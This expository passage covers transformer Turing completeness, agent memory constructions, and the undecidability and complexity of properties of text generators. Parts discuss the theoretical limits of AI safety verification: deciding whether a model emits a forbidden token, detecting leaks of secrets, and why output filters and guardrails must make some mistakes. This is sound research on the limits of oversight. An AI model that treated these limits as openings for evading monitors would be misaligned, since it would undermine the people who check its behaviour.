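The program, however, does some of the computation by finding patterns in the text, looking up cells and doing arithmetic on the head's position, which can become arbitrarily large. Schuurmans and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the earlier result and use the queue instead, so the software only has to move a window and append tokens. They translate U15,2 into a queue system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. Each rule specifies one or two symbols to add when a particular pair is at the front.

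They then wrote a single system prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001, a commercial Google model, and tested the model on every rule with greedy decoding. It applied all 2,027 correctly. They conclude that this model, with this decoding procedure, is a general-purpose computer.

The conclusion depends on the model being deterministic. The test checks each rule, but the induction holds only if each rule gives the same result every time the system uses it. If the model's answers varied at random, 2,027 correct answers in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of about 0.15%, or one error every 700 steps. Even at one error per million steps, a run of a million steps would succeed only 37% of the time.

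The model's contribution is also quite small. A table with 2,027 lines could replace it, and the queue provides the unlimited memory. The experiment shows that a trained model can follow a long list of exact rules, which the constructions with hand-picked weights cannot show. But it gives little evidence of what the model can compute in ordinary use, without this prompt or queue.

### Is a longer window like a longer tape?

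*Position* argues that proofs with growing windows or precision describe a family of transformers rather than a single model. It compares them with John Savage's 1972 theorem. If a Turing machine solves a problem in *T*(*n*) steps, then for each input length *n* there is a circuit with at most about *T*(*n*)² gates that solves the problem for inputs of that length. The theorem does not show that any one circuit is universal, because each input length needs a new circuit.

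A good reply is that in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the same finite set of weights works for every input length, and only the text and the number of bits in each intermediate result grow. A Turing machine likewise has a fixed, finite transition table and a tape that can grow without limit. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so it is strictly a finite automaton too, but we still call the programming languages on it Turing complete. *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* (2025) adds that by the same strict standard, human beings would be finite-state machines, since the molecules in a brain have only finitely many possible arrangements.

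The reply applies to some constructions better than others:

| Construction | What changes for longer computations | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | window and number of bits | one machine with more tape |
| Jiang and colleagues | window, number of bits and the factor log *n* on attention scores | one machine with more tape |
| Li and Wang | window and one distance in the position formula, which must suit the memory needed | one machine whose tape length someone sets in advance |
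| Low-precision softmax construction | window, depth and width | a family of circuits |
| Li and colleagues' circuit evaluation | window and position vectors, which contain the circuit | a family of circuits |

Even in the first row, the analogy is inexact, because adding bits changes every multiplication and addition in the transformer, whereas adding tape to a Turing machine doesn't change the part that computes. For long texts, Merrill and Sabharwal's scores need more digits than ordinary hardware provides. Someone could run the same weights at higher precision using software that does arithmetic with any number of digits, but this would be a different and much slower product.

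The analogy is weaker still for trained models, because a longer window can make them fail, whereas more tape never disrupts a Turing machine. Hand-picked weights come with a proof that they work at every length, but a trained model has no such guarantee beyond the lengths it was trained on. If training gave it a separate vector for each position, it has no vector for any position after the last.

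Fixed systems also need memory that can grow. The proofs put no size limit on the queue or the external memory, but real disks are finite. The disagreement is therefore about where the unlimited memory should be. The earlier theorems establish Turing completeness if "transformer" means a set of weights together with a rule for extending the text and the arithmetic precision, but not if it means a product with a given window and number format. For such a product, *Position* is right that the context manager determines whether the system is Turing complete.

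### Why fixed weights struggle with very long texts

An unlimited context window would not be enough for Turing completeness if the model's numerical precision stayed fixed. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) study what one set of weights can compute when the model can read and write texts of any length.

Their model uses rotary positions, a common scheme that rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to the distance between tokens. Every number has *q* decimal places, and anything larger than $10^q$ counts as infinite. They prove that no such model can solve arithmetic problems of every length, even with a chain of thought.

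Sums of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1 show why. Angles stored to *q* decimal places can take only finitely many values, so the position codes repeat after some number of tokens *C*. Suppose the text already contains a huge number of copies of "+1", and we insert *C* more. Each new token has the same vector and position code as many earlier ones, so it gets the same attention score.

If the exponential of the new tokens' scores rounds to zero, these tokens have no effect. Otherwise it is at least $10^{-q}$, and more than $10^{2q}$ earlier tokens have the same exponential, so softmax's denominator exceeds $10^q$ and counts as infinite. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the attention head outputs zero with or without the new tokens.

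This argument applies to each layer in turn, so the model outputs the same next token for both sums. The texts remain equivalent after that token and every later one, so the model writes the same chain of thought and the same answer for both, even though the sums have different values.

With seven decimal places, roughly the precision of 32-bit numbers, the argument needs more than $10^{14}$ copies. The argument also depends on the number format. In the floating-point formats that real hardware uses, a long sum usually stops growing well before it becomes infinite, so the details of the failure would differ.

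#### The effect of changing one token

Qiao and colleagues then remove the precision limit and find another difficulty. They change one token in a text of *n* tokens, other than the last, and measure how much the model's scores for the next token can change. For a model with *L* layers, they prove that

$$\text{change in scores}\;\le\; K\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where *K* depends on the model but not on the text. For any given model, the effect of a single token shrinks to zero as the text gets longer.

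The model's vectors are bounded in size, so all attention scores lie between some −*S* and *S*. At position *j*, softmax divides the attention among *j* tokens, giving each a weight of at most $e^{2S}/j$. After one layer, changing an earlier token therefore affects position *j* by at most a constant times 1/*j*.

In the second layer, position *j* also receives the change from every position in between. These contributions are proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and add up to about ln *j*. Attention again divides by *j*, which gives (ln *j*)/*j*. Each further layer adds another factor of ln *j*. The bound is tight up to a constant factor, because a model that gives every token equal attention in every layer reaches it.

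Both factors make the bound very weak for practical models. For 30 layers, even with *K* = 1, the right-hand side stays above 1 until the text has more than $10^{62}$ tokens. If scores can reach 10, $e^{2S}$ is about 500 million, so a single layer can concentrate almost all its attention on one token in any text of ordinary length. The theorem describes what happens once a text is long enough, and does not explain mistakes in a text of a million tokens.

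#### Choosing the right token by a clear margin

The bound matters for computations that depend on every token. Suppose the model's chosen token must score at least ε higher than any other token at every step, for some fixed ε > 0. Qiao and colleagues prove that no model of this kind can then solve every arithmetic problem, even with unlimited precision and a chain of thought.

If two long expressions differ in one symbol and have different values, the model's outputs for them must differ somewhere. Just before the first difference, the two texts are the same except for that symbol. In one text, token *a* must score at least ε higher than token *b*, and in the other, *b* must score at least as high as *a*. Changing the symbol must therefore change the gap between the two scores by at least ε, but the largest change it can cause shrinks to zero as the expressions get longer. The same proof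 works for expressions that differ in many symbols, as long as the number of differing symbols grows more slowly than *n* raised to some power below 1.

A margin between token scores matters when the software samples tokens at random, because tokens with similar scores have similar probabilities. A more basic problem is that random sampling can end a computation early. *Where is GPT in the Chomsky Hierarchy?* argues that since the model's numbers are bounded, the probability of the end token never falls below some constant *p*, even with an infinite window. A computation that needs *k* tokens before the end token then finishes with probability at most $(1-p)^k$, and generation eventually stops with probability 1. This argument doesn't apply to greedy decoding or to sampling that discards unlikely tokens.

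#### Why this does not contradict the softmax theorem

The proof of the dilution bound assumes bounded attention scores and units without jumps. The softmax construction of Jiang and colleagues avoids the bound because its two idealisations break these assumptions. The factor log *n* makes its attention scores unbounded, so one token can keep most of the attention however long the text is. Its threshold units let even a tiny difference between two counts change the output completely.

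Other constructions fall outside its assumptions. Average-hard attention gives the best match its full weight at any distance, and Pérez and colleagues use position numbers that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal use layer norm, which Qiao and colleagues leave out. In its simplest form, layer norm can enlarge a difference of 1/*n* to a fixed size. Practical versions add a small constant before dividing, which limits the enlargement, so a similar bound probably holds for them.

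With greedy decoding, the winning token needs only a tiny advantage over the others. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether their model with unlimited precision is Turing complete in this case. They do prove that training would almost never find suitable weights if the training procedure spreads its probability smoothly over the possible weights and each problem has only a limited number of acceptable chains of thought.

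The proof concerns the constants that the last layer adds to each token's score. A model can tell apart the two expressions in the previous argument only if the difference between its constants for *a* and *b* lies in a certain interval. As the expressions get longer, the width of this interval shrinks to zero. A model that handles all lengths needs a difference that lies in every interval, so at most one value works, and the probability of getting one exact value from a continuous range is zero.

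Weights very close to the right value could still handle all expressions up to an enormous length. Qiao and colleagues explain that the result also doesn't carry over to real computers. At fixed precision there are only finitely many sets of weights, and training may reach any of them with positive probability. A fixed number format also means that any two different scores differ by at least one unit in the last place, and later layers can enlarge that difference.

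### Agents with a memory

Many current products already let a model read and write a memory. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, which is the code that builds the prompts, calls external tools and tracks the state of the task. The harness therefore includes the context manager.

Qiao and colleagues prove that agents of this kind are Turing complete with transformers of fixed precision. Their memory contains the machine's tape, with a marked block next to the head that gives the machine's current state in binary. In each cycle:

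1. A transformer checks the memory for the code of the halting state and decides whether to continue.
2. A search tool copies the state block and one symbol on either side of it.
3. A second transformer reads this short segment, looks up the transition and writes a replacement.
4. Another tool pastes the replacement into the memory and adds a blank at each end, so the tape never runs out.

Each cycle performs one step of the Turing machine. The tools are the same for every machine and take time proportional to the length of the memory. The transformers' size and precision depend on the number of states and symbols but not on the input. One transformer can do both jobs if a special token in the prompt specifies which one is required.

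This is compatible with the result about long sums, because the transformer that computes the transitions reads only a short segment. But the transformer that decides when to stop reads the whole memory, so the construction still assumes an unlimited window. A small change would remove this assumption. The halting code is inside the state block, so this transformer could also use just the short segment.

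#### An experiment with arithmetic

Qiao and colleagues also compared single models with agents on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. They used Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air, three open models well behind the best of 2026. The single model had to fit its answer and any reasoning into one response of up to 1,024 tokens.

The agent used the same model to choose the next operation in one call and calculate the result in another. A program then wrote the result into the expression. For 15/5 + 19/3, the first division left 3 + 19/3 in the memory, the second turned 19/3 into a single fraction, and the addition gave 28/3. The program did no arithmetic and didn't check the answers.

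With 30 operators, the agents were ahead by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. On short expressions they were sometimes no better or even worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. For GLM, the errors over all 1,300 expressions were:

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off or badly formatted output | 11 | 90 |
| Mathematical mistakes | 341 | 126 |
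| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |

Of the agent's 126 mathematical mistakes, 60 came from choosing operations in the wrong order and 66 from wrong calculations. In a further test, GLM and Qwen had eight attempts at each expression, but the agents still did better on the longer ones.

These expressions all fit easily into the models' context windows, so they are far too short to test the theorems. The agent could also write many more tokens in total, and a program copied the unchanged parts of the expression for it. The experiment therefore supports the more practical claim that models make fewer mistakes in a long calculation when software keeps the intermediate results and each call handles only one step.

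## Which properties of open-ended generation are undecidable?

A transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can run any program, and so can a fixed model whose software gives it a memory that grows. The halting problem therefore applies to both, which makes some questions about their text undecidable in general. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every generator, whether it will ever write a certain word. It is still possible to check whether the word is among the first thousand tokens by generating them. These results assume greedy decoding and no cap on text length. A cap makes many of the questions decidable, and random sampling changes what the questions mean.

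### Rice's theorem for generators

Rice's theorem is about functions, so we first have to define the function that a generator computes. Suppose a generator *G* writes its chain of thought, then a marker, then its answer, then the end token. For a prompt *x*, let

$$f_G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the answer} & \text{if } G \text{ writes the end token}\\ \text{undefined} & \text{if } G \text{ never stops}\end{cases}$$

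Two generators compute the same function if they fail to stop on the same prompts and give the same answers on all others, even if their chains of thought are completely different. An input-output property of a generator $G$ depends only on $f_G$, the function that $G$ computes.

The proof needs two facts about generators. A program can turn any Turing machine's transition table into the weights of a generator that computes the same function, and a Turing machine can run any generator. Now let *P* be an input-output property that some generators have and others lack, and suppose an algorithm *D* decides it. Following Bédard's proof for Turing machines, we can use *D* to solve the halting problem:

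1. Take a generator that never stops on any prompt, and suppose it lacks *P*. (If it has *P*, we work with "not *P*" instead, which *D* decides just as well.)
2. Pick a generator *K* that has *P*.
3. Given a machine *M* and an input *w*, write the transition table of a new machine. It sets its prompt *x* aside and runs *M* on *w*. If that run halts, it runs *K* on *x* and outputs *K*'s answer.
4. Translate this table into the weights of a generator *G*.

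If *M* halts on *w*, *G* gives the same answers as *K*, only later, so it has *P*. If *M* runs forever, *G* never answers anything, so it lacks *P*. We could therefore determine whether *M* halts on *w* by running *D* on the weights of *G*, but no algorithm can do that for every *M* and *w*. Building *G* always takes a finite time, because steps 3 and 4 only require writing down a table and some weights, not running *M*.

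By the same construction, an algorithm that could confirm the absence of *P* in every generator that lacks it could also confirm that a machine runs forever whenever it does, which is impossible. So if a generator that never answers has some nontrivial input-output property, no algorithm can confirm that property in every generator that has it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves the corresponding result for programs in general. For generators, such properties include "never answers with a 1" and, for any task with at least one possible wrong answer, "gives no wrong answers", since a generator that never answers is never wrong.

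### A token that appears only if a machine halts

People often care about the whole text, not just the answer. For example, they may want to know whether a forbidden token X ever appears, either in the chain of thought or after it. A direct reduction proves that this question is undecidable, without using Rice's theorem.

The translation from machines to weights gives each possible step of *M* its own token. We add a token X that stands for no step, and make the model write X after any step that puts *M* into its halting state, followed by the end token. The generator then writes X exactly when *M* halts.

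For example, given the machine that adds one to a binary number and the input 1011, the generator writes the eleven tokens for the machine's steps and then X. If we change the last line of the table so that the machine moves right and stays in the state "return" when it reaches the blank at the right end, it runs along the blank tape forever and X never appears. This is easy to see from the table of such a small machine, but no single method can determine for every machine whether X will appear.

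*M* can also be a machine whose behaviour nobody has worked out. Pérez-Acle considers a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle's paper appeared in November 2026. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with the program, and mathematicians have checked even numbers beyond 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but neither result is a proof. A generator built from this program needs only a small transition table, and proving that the generator never writes X would prove Goldbach's conjecture.

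*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) states that such reductions assume the initial computation does not itself cause a violation and the violation still happens once that computation halts. Both conditions hold here because none of the tokens for *M*'s steps is X. The first would fail if the rule forbade long texts, because simulating *M* would then break the rule.

### How hard is each claim?

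Undecidable questions vary in difficulty. For some, an algorithm can eventually confirm every true case. For others, it can only refute every false case, and for the hardest, no algorithm can do either.

| Claim about a generator | Can an algorithm confirm every true case? | Can it refute every false case? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes X on this prompt | Yes | No | Σ₁ |
| It never writes X on this prompt | No | Yes | Π₁ |
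| It writes X on some prompt | Yes | No | Σ₁ |
| It never writes X on any prompt | No | Yes | Π₁ |
| It gives the same answer, or no answer, to both of two prompts | No | No | between the levels |
| It stops on every prompt | No | No | Π₂ |
| It agrees with another model on every prompt | No | No | Π₂ |

The symbols in the last column classify claims by their logical form. A Σ₁ claim has the form "there is a number of steps after which this has happened", where a computer can check whether it has happened after any given number of steps. A Π₁ claim has the form "at every step, this has not happened". A Π₂ claim combines the two, as in "for every prompt, there is a number of steps after which the model has stopped".

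The first two rows are the halting problem and its opposite, with "writes X" in place of "halts". After a million tokens without X, the next token could still be X.

To search for *some* prompt on which X appears, we work in rounds. In round *k*, we run the generator on the first *k* prompts for *k* tokens each, because it may run forever on the first prompt if we test them one after another. If the seventh prompt leads to X after 5,000 tokens, we find it in round 5,000. Whether such a prompt exists is still undecidable, because a generator can ignore its prompt, simulate *M* and write X if *M* halts.

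#### Two prompts with different secrets

The fifth claim concerns models with access to confidential information. Pérez-Acle requires that a program publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives, and proves that no algorithm can confirm every case of compliance, nor can any algorithm confirm every leak.

For a text generator, the result depends on whether an observer can see the chain of thought. If the observer sees every token, we can easily confirm a leak by running the generator on both prompts and comparing the texts token by token. Every pass produces a token, so any difference appears at some finite position.

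If the observer sees only the answer, a missing answer is ambiguous, because the model may be about to finish or may never finish. Two examples show that this makes both directions impossible:

- On the first prompt the model runs forever, and on the second it simulates *M* and then answers "yes". The two prompts get the same treatment exactly when *M* never halts, so an algorithm that confirmed every case of equal treatment would solve the halting problem.
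- On the first prompt the model answers "yes" at once, and on the second it simulates *M* and then answers "yes". Now the treatment *differs* exactly when *M* never halts, so no algorithm can confirm every difference either.

Hiding the chain of thought therefore makes this claim harder to test, even though the model's computation is the same.

#### Stopping on every prompt

A similar construction shows that no algorithm can refute every false claim that a generator stops on every prompt. A generator can ignore its prompt, simulate a Turing machine *M* and stop only if *M* halts. The claim is then false exactly when *M* runs forever, and no algorithm can detect every machine that runs forever.

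For the other direction, the generator simulates *M* for *n* steps when given a prompt of *n* tokens. If *M* has halted by then, the generator runs forever; otherwise, it stops. The generator therefore stops on every prompt exactly when *M* never halts, so no algorithm can confirm every true claim either.

Suppose we had a device that always answered halting questions correctly. One question would settle whether a generator ever writes X on a given prompt. One question would also settle whether it writes X on at least one prompt, because we could ask whether the search in rounds ever ends. A few questions would settle the claim about two secrets. But to confirm that a generator stops on every prompt, we would have to ask about infinitely many prompts. We could use the device to refute the claim by finding a prompt on which the generator runs forever, but by a classical theorem, no procedure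 that uses the device can confirm every true case. The last two claims in the table are therefore one level harder.

Deciding whether two models agree on every prompt is at least as hard as deciding whether a generator stops on every prompt. Given any generator *G*, we can build a second one that runs *G* and then answers "ok" instead of giving *G*'s answer. This second generator agrees on every prompt with a model that always answers "ok" immediately if and only if *G* always stops. Deciding agreement is also no harder, because agreement too has the form "for every … there is …". For every prompt and every step by which either model has answered, there must be a step by which the other has given the same answer.

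Chen and colleagues had already proved similar results for recurrent language models in 2018, according to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023). They showed that no algorithm can decide whether two such models are equivalent or whether generation ends with probability one, and that no algorithm can always find the most probable text or the smallest equivalent network. Those proofs also work by simulating a Turing machine.

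### One model and every prompt

One could object that nobody needs a method that works for all possible generators, since a company with one model only wants to know about that model.

For one model and one prompt, whether the model writes X is decidable. Either it writes X or it doesn't, so a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer. We may not know which, but decidability requires only that a correct program exists. The same is true of any finite list of models and prompts, because a table of the correct answers exists even if nobody can fill it in. A question can therefore be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases.

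A single model provides infinitely many cases, because it can receive infinitely many prompts. If its weights simulate a universal Turing machine, the prompt can contain any program. Qiu, Xu, Bao and Tong built such a model in *Ask, and it shall be given*, with a vocabulary of 23 tokens and weights that contain only the numbers 0, ½, 1, 2 and 3.

#### A programming language for prompts

A Turing machine's table is awkward to put in a prompt, because the machine may have any number of states while the vocabulary is fixed. Qiu and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language. A program is a numbered list of instructions for two tapes, A and B, whose cells contain 0 or 1. An instruction can move a head one cell, write a 0 or a 1, or halt. It can also jump to another instruction if the cell under a head contains a specified value, 0 or 1.

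A jump can go to any instruction, and the vocabulary is too small to have a token for each destination. The prompt instead encodes the jump's distance, with one minus sign for each instruction to go back or one plus sign for each instruction to go forward.

For example, consider this program:

- Instruction 0: move right on tape A.
- Instruction 1: if the cell on tape A contains a 1, jump back to instruction 0.
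- Instruction 2: halt.

An empty tape contains only 0s, so the model moves right once, records that the test failed, halts and writes its (empty) answer. If we change one token of the prompt so that instruction 1 tests for a 0 instead, the model moves right, jumps back, and repeats this forever.

The construction translates a Turing machine with two tapes and *K* states, not counting the halting state, into 27*K* + 1 instructions. Each state takes 27. Three test which of the four combinations of symbols is under the two heads, and each combination has a block of six instructions that write and move on both tapes and jump to the next state. The jump takes two of those six, one for a cell containing 0 and one for a cell containing 1, because the language has no unconditional jump. The remaining instruction halts.

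#### How one set of weights runs every program

The model's chain of thought records each instruction as it carries it out. To find the next instruction, a forward pass must compute the current position in the program, which is the number of instructions carried out so far, corrected for jumps. It does this much as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction computes the position of the head, then uses another attention calculation to find the instruction with that number in the prompt. The model uses the same technique to look up the tapes.

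The prompt supplies the input as a fake piece of chain of thought. It records steps the model never carried out, which write the input onto tape A and then jump back to instruction 0. These steps are indistinguishable from the model's own, so the model starts the program with the input already on the tape.

A computation of *t* steps on a machine with one or two tapes takes a number of tokens proportional to *t*. Machines with more tapes need up to about *t* log *t* tokens, because simulating many tapes on two takes extra steps. The precision grows with the logarithm of *n* + *t*, where *n* is the length of the input. Qiu and colleagues conclude that one set of weights is nearly as efficient as a separate transformer for each task.

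But the constant factors can be large. Each state has eight jumps to other states, and each jump needs one sign for every instruction it skips. The prompt for a 100-state machine can therefore exceed a million tokens, and a single step of that machine can take over 2,000 tokens. The construction also assumes average-hard attention and an unlimited context window, and Qiu and colleagues do not show that training would find such weights.

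#### What this means for a fixed model

The model writes a colon only after reaching a halt instruction, to mark the start of its answer. A colon therefore appears if and only if the program in the prompt halts, so no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether the model, with these fixed weights, will ever write one.

Rice's theorem also applies. We can treat the first part of a prompt, such as the instructions a company places before each user's message, as a program and the rest as its input. If some instructions give Qiu and colleagues' model a particular input-output property and others don't, no algorithm can decide which ones do. Determining whether given instructions make the model stop on every user message is again one level harder.

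A trained model has this problem only if it can simulate a universal machine as reliably. The closest case is the Gemini model that Schuurmans and colleagues tested on the rules of a universal machine. If it always applies those rules correctly and its queue can grow without limit, no algorithm can decide which starting texts make it halt. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) likewise attributes the undecidability of agents to the loop and tools around the model, not to the model itself.

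### A true claim that a theory cannot prove

Any yes-or-no question about a single model with a single prompt is decidable, but a claim about that model and prompt can be unprovable. Let *T* be a mathematical theory whose axioms a program can list and whose proofs a program can check. We assume that *T* is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and that it can prove the outcome of any computation that has finished. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove all such outcomes, and so can ZFC, the usual axioms for mathematics.

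Consider a program that goes through every possible proof in *T*, looking for a proof that the program itself never halts, and halts if it finds one. Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to refer to itself in this way. If we put this program into a prompt for Qiu and colleagues' model, the claim that the program never halts is equivalent to the claim that the model never writes a colon on that prompt.

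Suppose *T* proves that the model never writes a colon. The program eventually finds the proof and halts, so the model writes a colon. *T* can prove the outcome of any finished computation, so it also proves that the model writes a colon, which makes *T* inconsistent. But we assumed that *T* is consistent, so it has no such proof. The program therefore searches forever, and it is true that the model never writes a colon, though *T* cannot prove it.

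Bédard proves that such cases exist without constructing one. If a theory proved every true claim that a machine runs forever, an algorithm could confirm all these claims by searching the theory's proofs, but no algorithm can confirm them all. The argument also requires that the theory never prove such a claim when it is false, which our two assumptions guarantee. If a machine halts, *T* proves that it halts, so a consistent *T* can't also prove that it runs forever.

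We proved that the sentence is true by assuming that *T* is consistent. A stronger theory that has this assumption as an axiom can prove it too. But a program can also list the stronger theory, so that theory fails for another prompt. The same is true of every such theory, although no single prompt makes all of them fail.

These prompts need not be extremely complex. Programmers have built Turing machines with fewer than 750 states that search for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, such a machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In Qiu and colleagues' language, the machine takes about 20,000 instructions. Pérez-Acle also gives a general bound. Any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program fails to approve some safe program that is only a constant number of bits longer than the rules.

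All these examples involve programs designed to defeat a proof system. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction arises in such adversarial programs rather than in typical ones. A trained model is neither random nor designed to defeat a proof system, so neither the theorem nor the simulations show whether its good behaviour can be proved.

### Where Rice's theorem stops

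Rice's theorem covers only nontrivial properties of a program's input-output behavior, though writers often shorten it to say that every nontrivial property of programs is undecidable. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) more accurately says "non-trivial semantic property", but its examples include whether a program can reach a certain line and whether it uses memory safely. These are not input-output properties, since two programs can compute the same function even if only one of them ever reaches line 40. They are still undecidable, but the proof is a separate reduction like the one for token X.

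An algorithm can decide claims about how a model is built and about its first *k* tokens on a given prompt, just as it can decide the corresponding claims about Turing machines. It can even prove that a model never writes token X by checking that X is not in the vocabulary.

#### The first token on every prompt

This depends on the prompt being given. Whether *some* prompt makes X the first token is undecidable. Generating that token takes only a single pass, which can't simulate a long computation but can check a record of one included in the prompt.

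Suppose the prompt is meant to be a complete record of *M*'s steps from a blank tape. In the constructions with one token per step, every position already computes the next step, so the position after it can check that step against the prompt. One more attention calculation detects whether any check failed. If none did, and the last step puts *M* into its halting state, the model outputs X. A prompt that leads to X exists exactly when *M* halts.

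The checks at all positions run in parallel, so a constant number of layers is enough. Limiting the number of generated tokens therefore doesn't make every question decidable if prompts can be arbitrarily long.

#### Claims about the chain of thought

Rice's theorem as usually stated also doesn't cover claims about the chain of thought, because two models can compute the same function with different chains. For example, one model may determine whether a string has an odd number of 1s by writing a running answer after each bit, while another gives the answer directly. Whether the chain contains the word "odd" is therefore not an input-output property.

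*The Two Boundaries* (2026) handles a related problem by redefining output. It treats a program as a function that maps each input to a pair: an output and a trace of the program's effects. A claim about the trace is then a claim about this function, and the paper applies Rice's theorem to it. This can work if the trace contains only outside effects, such as sending a message or deleting a file, because the program can then simulate *M* without adding to the trace.

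Rice's theorem does not carry over if the whole chain of thought counts as output. For example, "the first token on this prompt is 'Yes'" is a nontrivial property of the function from prompts to chains, but a single forward pass decides it. The proof of Rice's theorem has *G* simulate *M* before copying *K*, and it requires *G* to have the same output as *K*. Here the simulation appears in the chain, so the outputs differ. Proving that a property of the chain is undecidable therefore takes a reduction specific to that property, and for some properties no such reduction exists.

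Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody can decide in general whether an intelligent machine will harm people. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) replies that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, such as being contained or moral, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible. Whether it is possible depends on the definition of the trait.

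#### Checking a finished text

Rice's theorem also does not directly apply to checking an existing text. A simple search can determine whether a given text contains a banned phrase, even though it is undecidable whether a generator will ever write that phrase. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study filters that inspect each output before anyone uses it. They assume that the model could produce any finite text, as it can when it samples at random and never discards a token. Under that assumption, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden.

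A list of banned phrases meets this condition. A ban on programs that would delete a file when run does not, because a program can simulate *M* first and delete the file afterwards. Amer and colleagues prove that every filter for such a rule makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, we could list them, correct each one and obtain a perfect filter. They also explain that the proof does not show how often a filter is wrong in practice, since the mistakes may all be texts that hardly anyone would write. Software can enforce some rules of this kind by monitoring the program while it runs. For example, the software can stop the program just before it deletes a file, without predicting whether it ever will.

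## Which limits make the questions decidable again, and at what cost?

A question can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases, so the prompt, the output or the memory must be unlimited. If both the prompt and the output have a maximum length, a computer could in principle check every case. Capping only one of them is often not enough. Even with both caps, there are usually far too many cases to check one by one, so the question can be answered in practice only if there is a faster method.

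### Capping the prompt and the output

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, there are $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible full-length prompts. Shorter prompts add about 0.001% to that number. A computer that tested a million prompts per second would take 32 years to test all three-token prompts and about three million years to test all four-token prompts.

Suppose the prompt and the output are each limited to *k* tokens. Complexity theory describes how the computation needed to answer these questions grows, relative either to *k* or to the number of digits in *k*. The two measures give very different results because a limit of a million tokens takes only seven digits to write.

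| Question, with at most *k* tokens of prompt and output | Cost compared with *k* | Cost compared with the digits of *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Does this prompt lead to X? | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Does some prompt lead to X? | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is a prompt that leads to X, and checking it takes at most *k* passes. EXPTIME and NEXPTIME are the exponential-time counterparts of P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) and NP. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class.

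*The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves the results in the second row for a single pass. Adding a chain of thought of at most *k* tokens doesn't change the complexity class, because the certificate is still a prompt and can still be checked in polynomial time.

The second question is hard because answering it would also solve Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete. For a logical formula with 300 variables, we can build a model that reads 300 bits as truth values and writes X if they make the formula true. Attention can collect the bits in one vector, and feed-forward layers can evaluate the formula. A prompt that leads to X exists exactly when some truth values satisfy the formula, so a fast method for finding out whether any short prompt produces a given first token would solve every problem in NP quickly.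 The results in the right-hand column don't depend on whether P equals NP, since the hardest problems in EXPTIME and NEXPTIME provably take more than polynomial time.

If the output may go on forever but the software shows the model only the latest *N* tokens, the text must eventually repeat. A checker can detect this without storing all the earlier windows, by counting the model's passes and stopping once the count exceeds the number of possible windows. For a window of a million tokens, the counter needs only about two megabytes of memory, but counting to $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ would take impossibly long.

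This makes the question PSPACE-complete, which means that a checker needs only polynomial memory to answer it and that no problem solvable with polynomial memory is harder. The hardness follows from Li and Wang's construction, which turns a machine with *N* tape cells into a generator with a window of about *N* tokens. Checking every prompt that fits into the window also takes only polynomial memory, because the checker can go through the prompts one at a time and reuse the same memory.

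### A bounded version of Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem shows that every nontrivial input-output property of Turing-complete systems is undecidable. A weaker counterpart applies to systems with a maximum length, where such properties are decidable but probably slow to decide.

A generator with both caps computes a finite function from prompts to "X appears" or "X does not appear", so a circuit can compute the same function. *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory* (Borchert and Stephan, 1996) proves that deciding any claim about how many inputs make a circuit output 1 is UP-hard if the claim holds for some numbers and fails for others. For a generator, such claims include "no prompt leads to X", "at most ten prompts lead to X" and "the number of prompts that lead to X is even".

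UP contains the problems in NP for which a yes answer has exactly one proof. An example is whether the largest prime factor of a given number ends in 7. The proof is the number's list of prime factors, which is unique. A fast method for deciding even one of these counting claims would therefore allow large numbers to be factored quickly, which much of today's encryption assumes is hard.

The proof takes only a few steps:

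1. Since the claim holds for some numbers and fails for others, there is a number *k* where it changes between *k* and *k* + 1. Say it holds for *k* and fails for *k* + 1.
2. Take any question in UP. A circuit can check proposed proofs, and it accepts one input if the answer is yes and none if the answer is no.
3. Enlarge the circuit so that it also accepts exactly *k* extra inputs. It now accepts *k* + 1 inputs if the answer is yes and *k* if it is no.
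4. Deciding the claim for the enlarged circuit answers the question.

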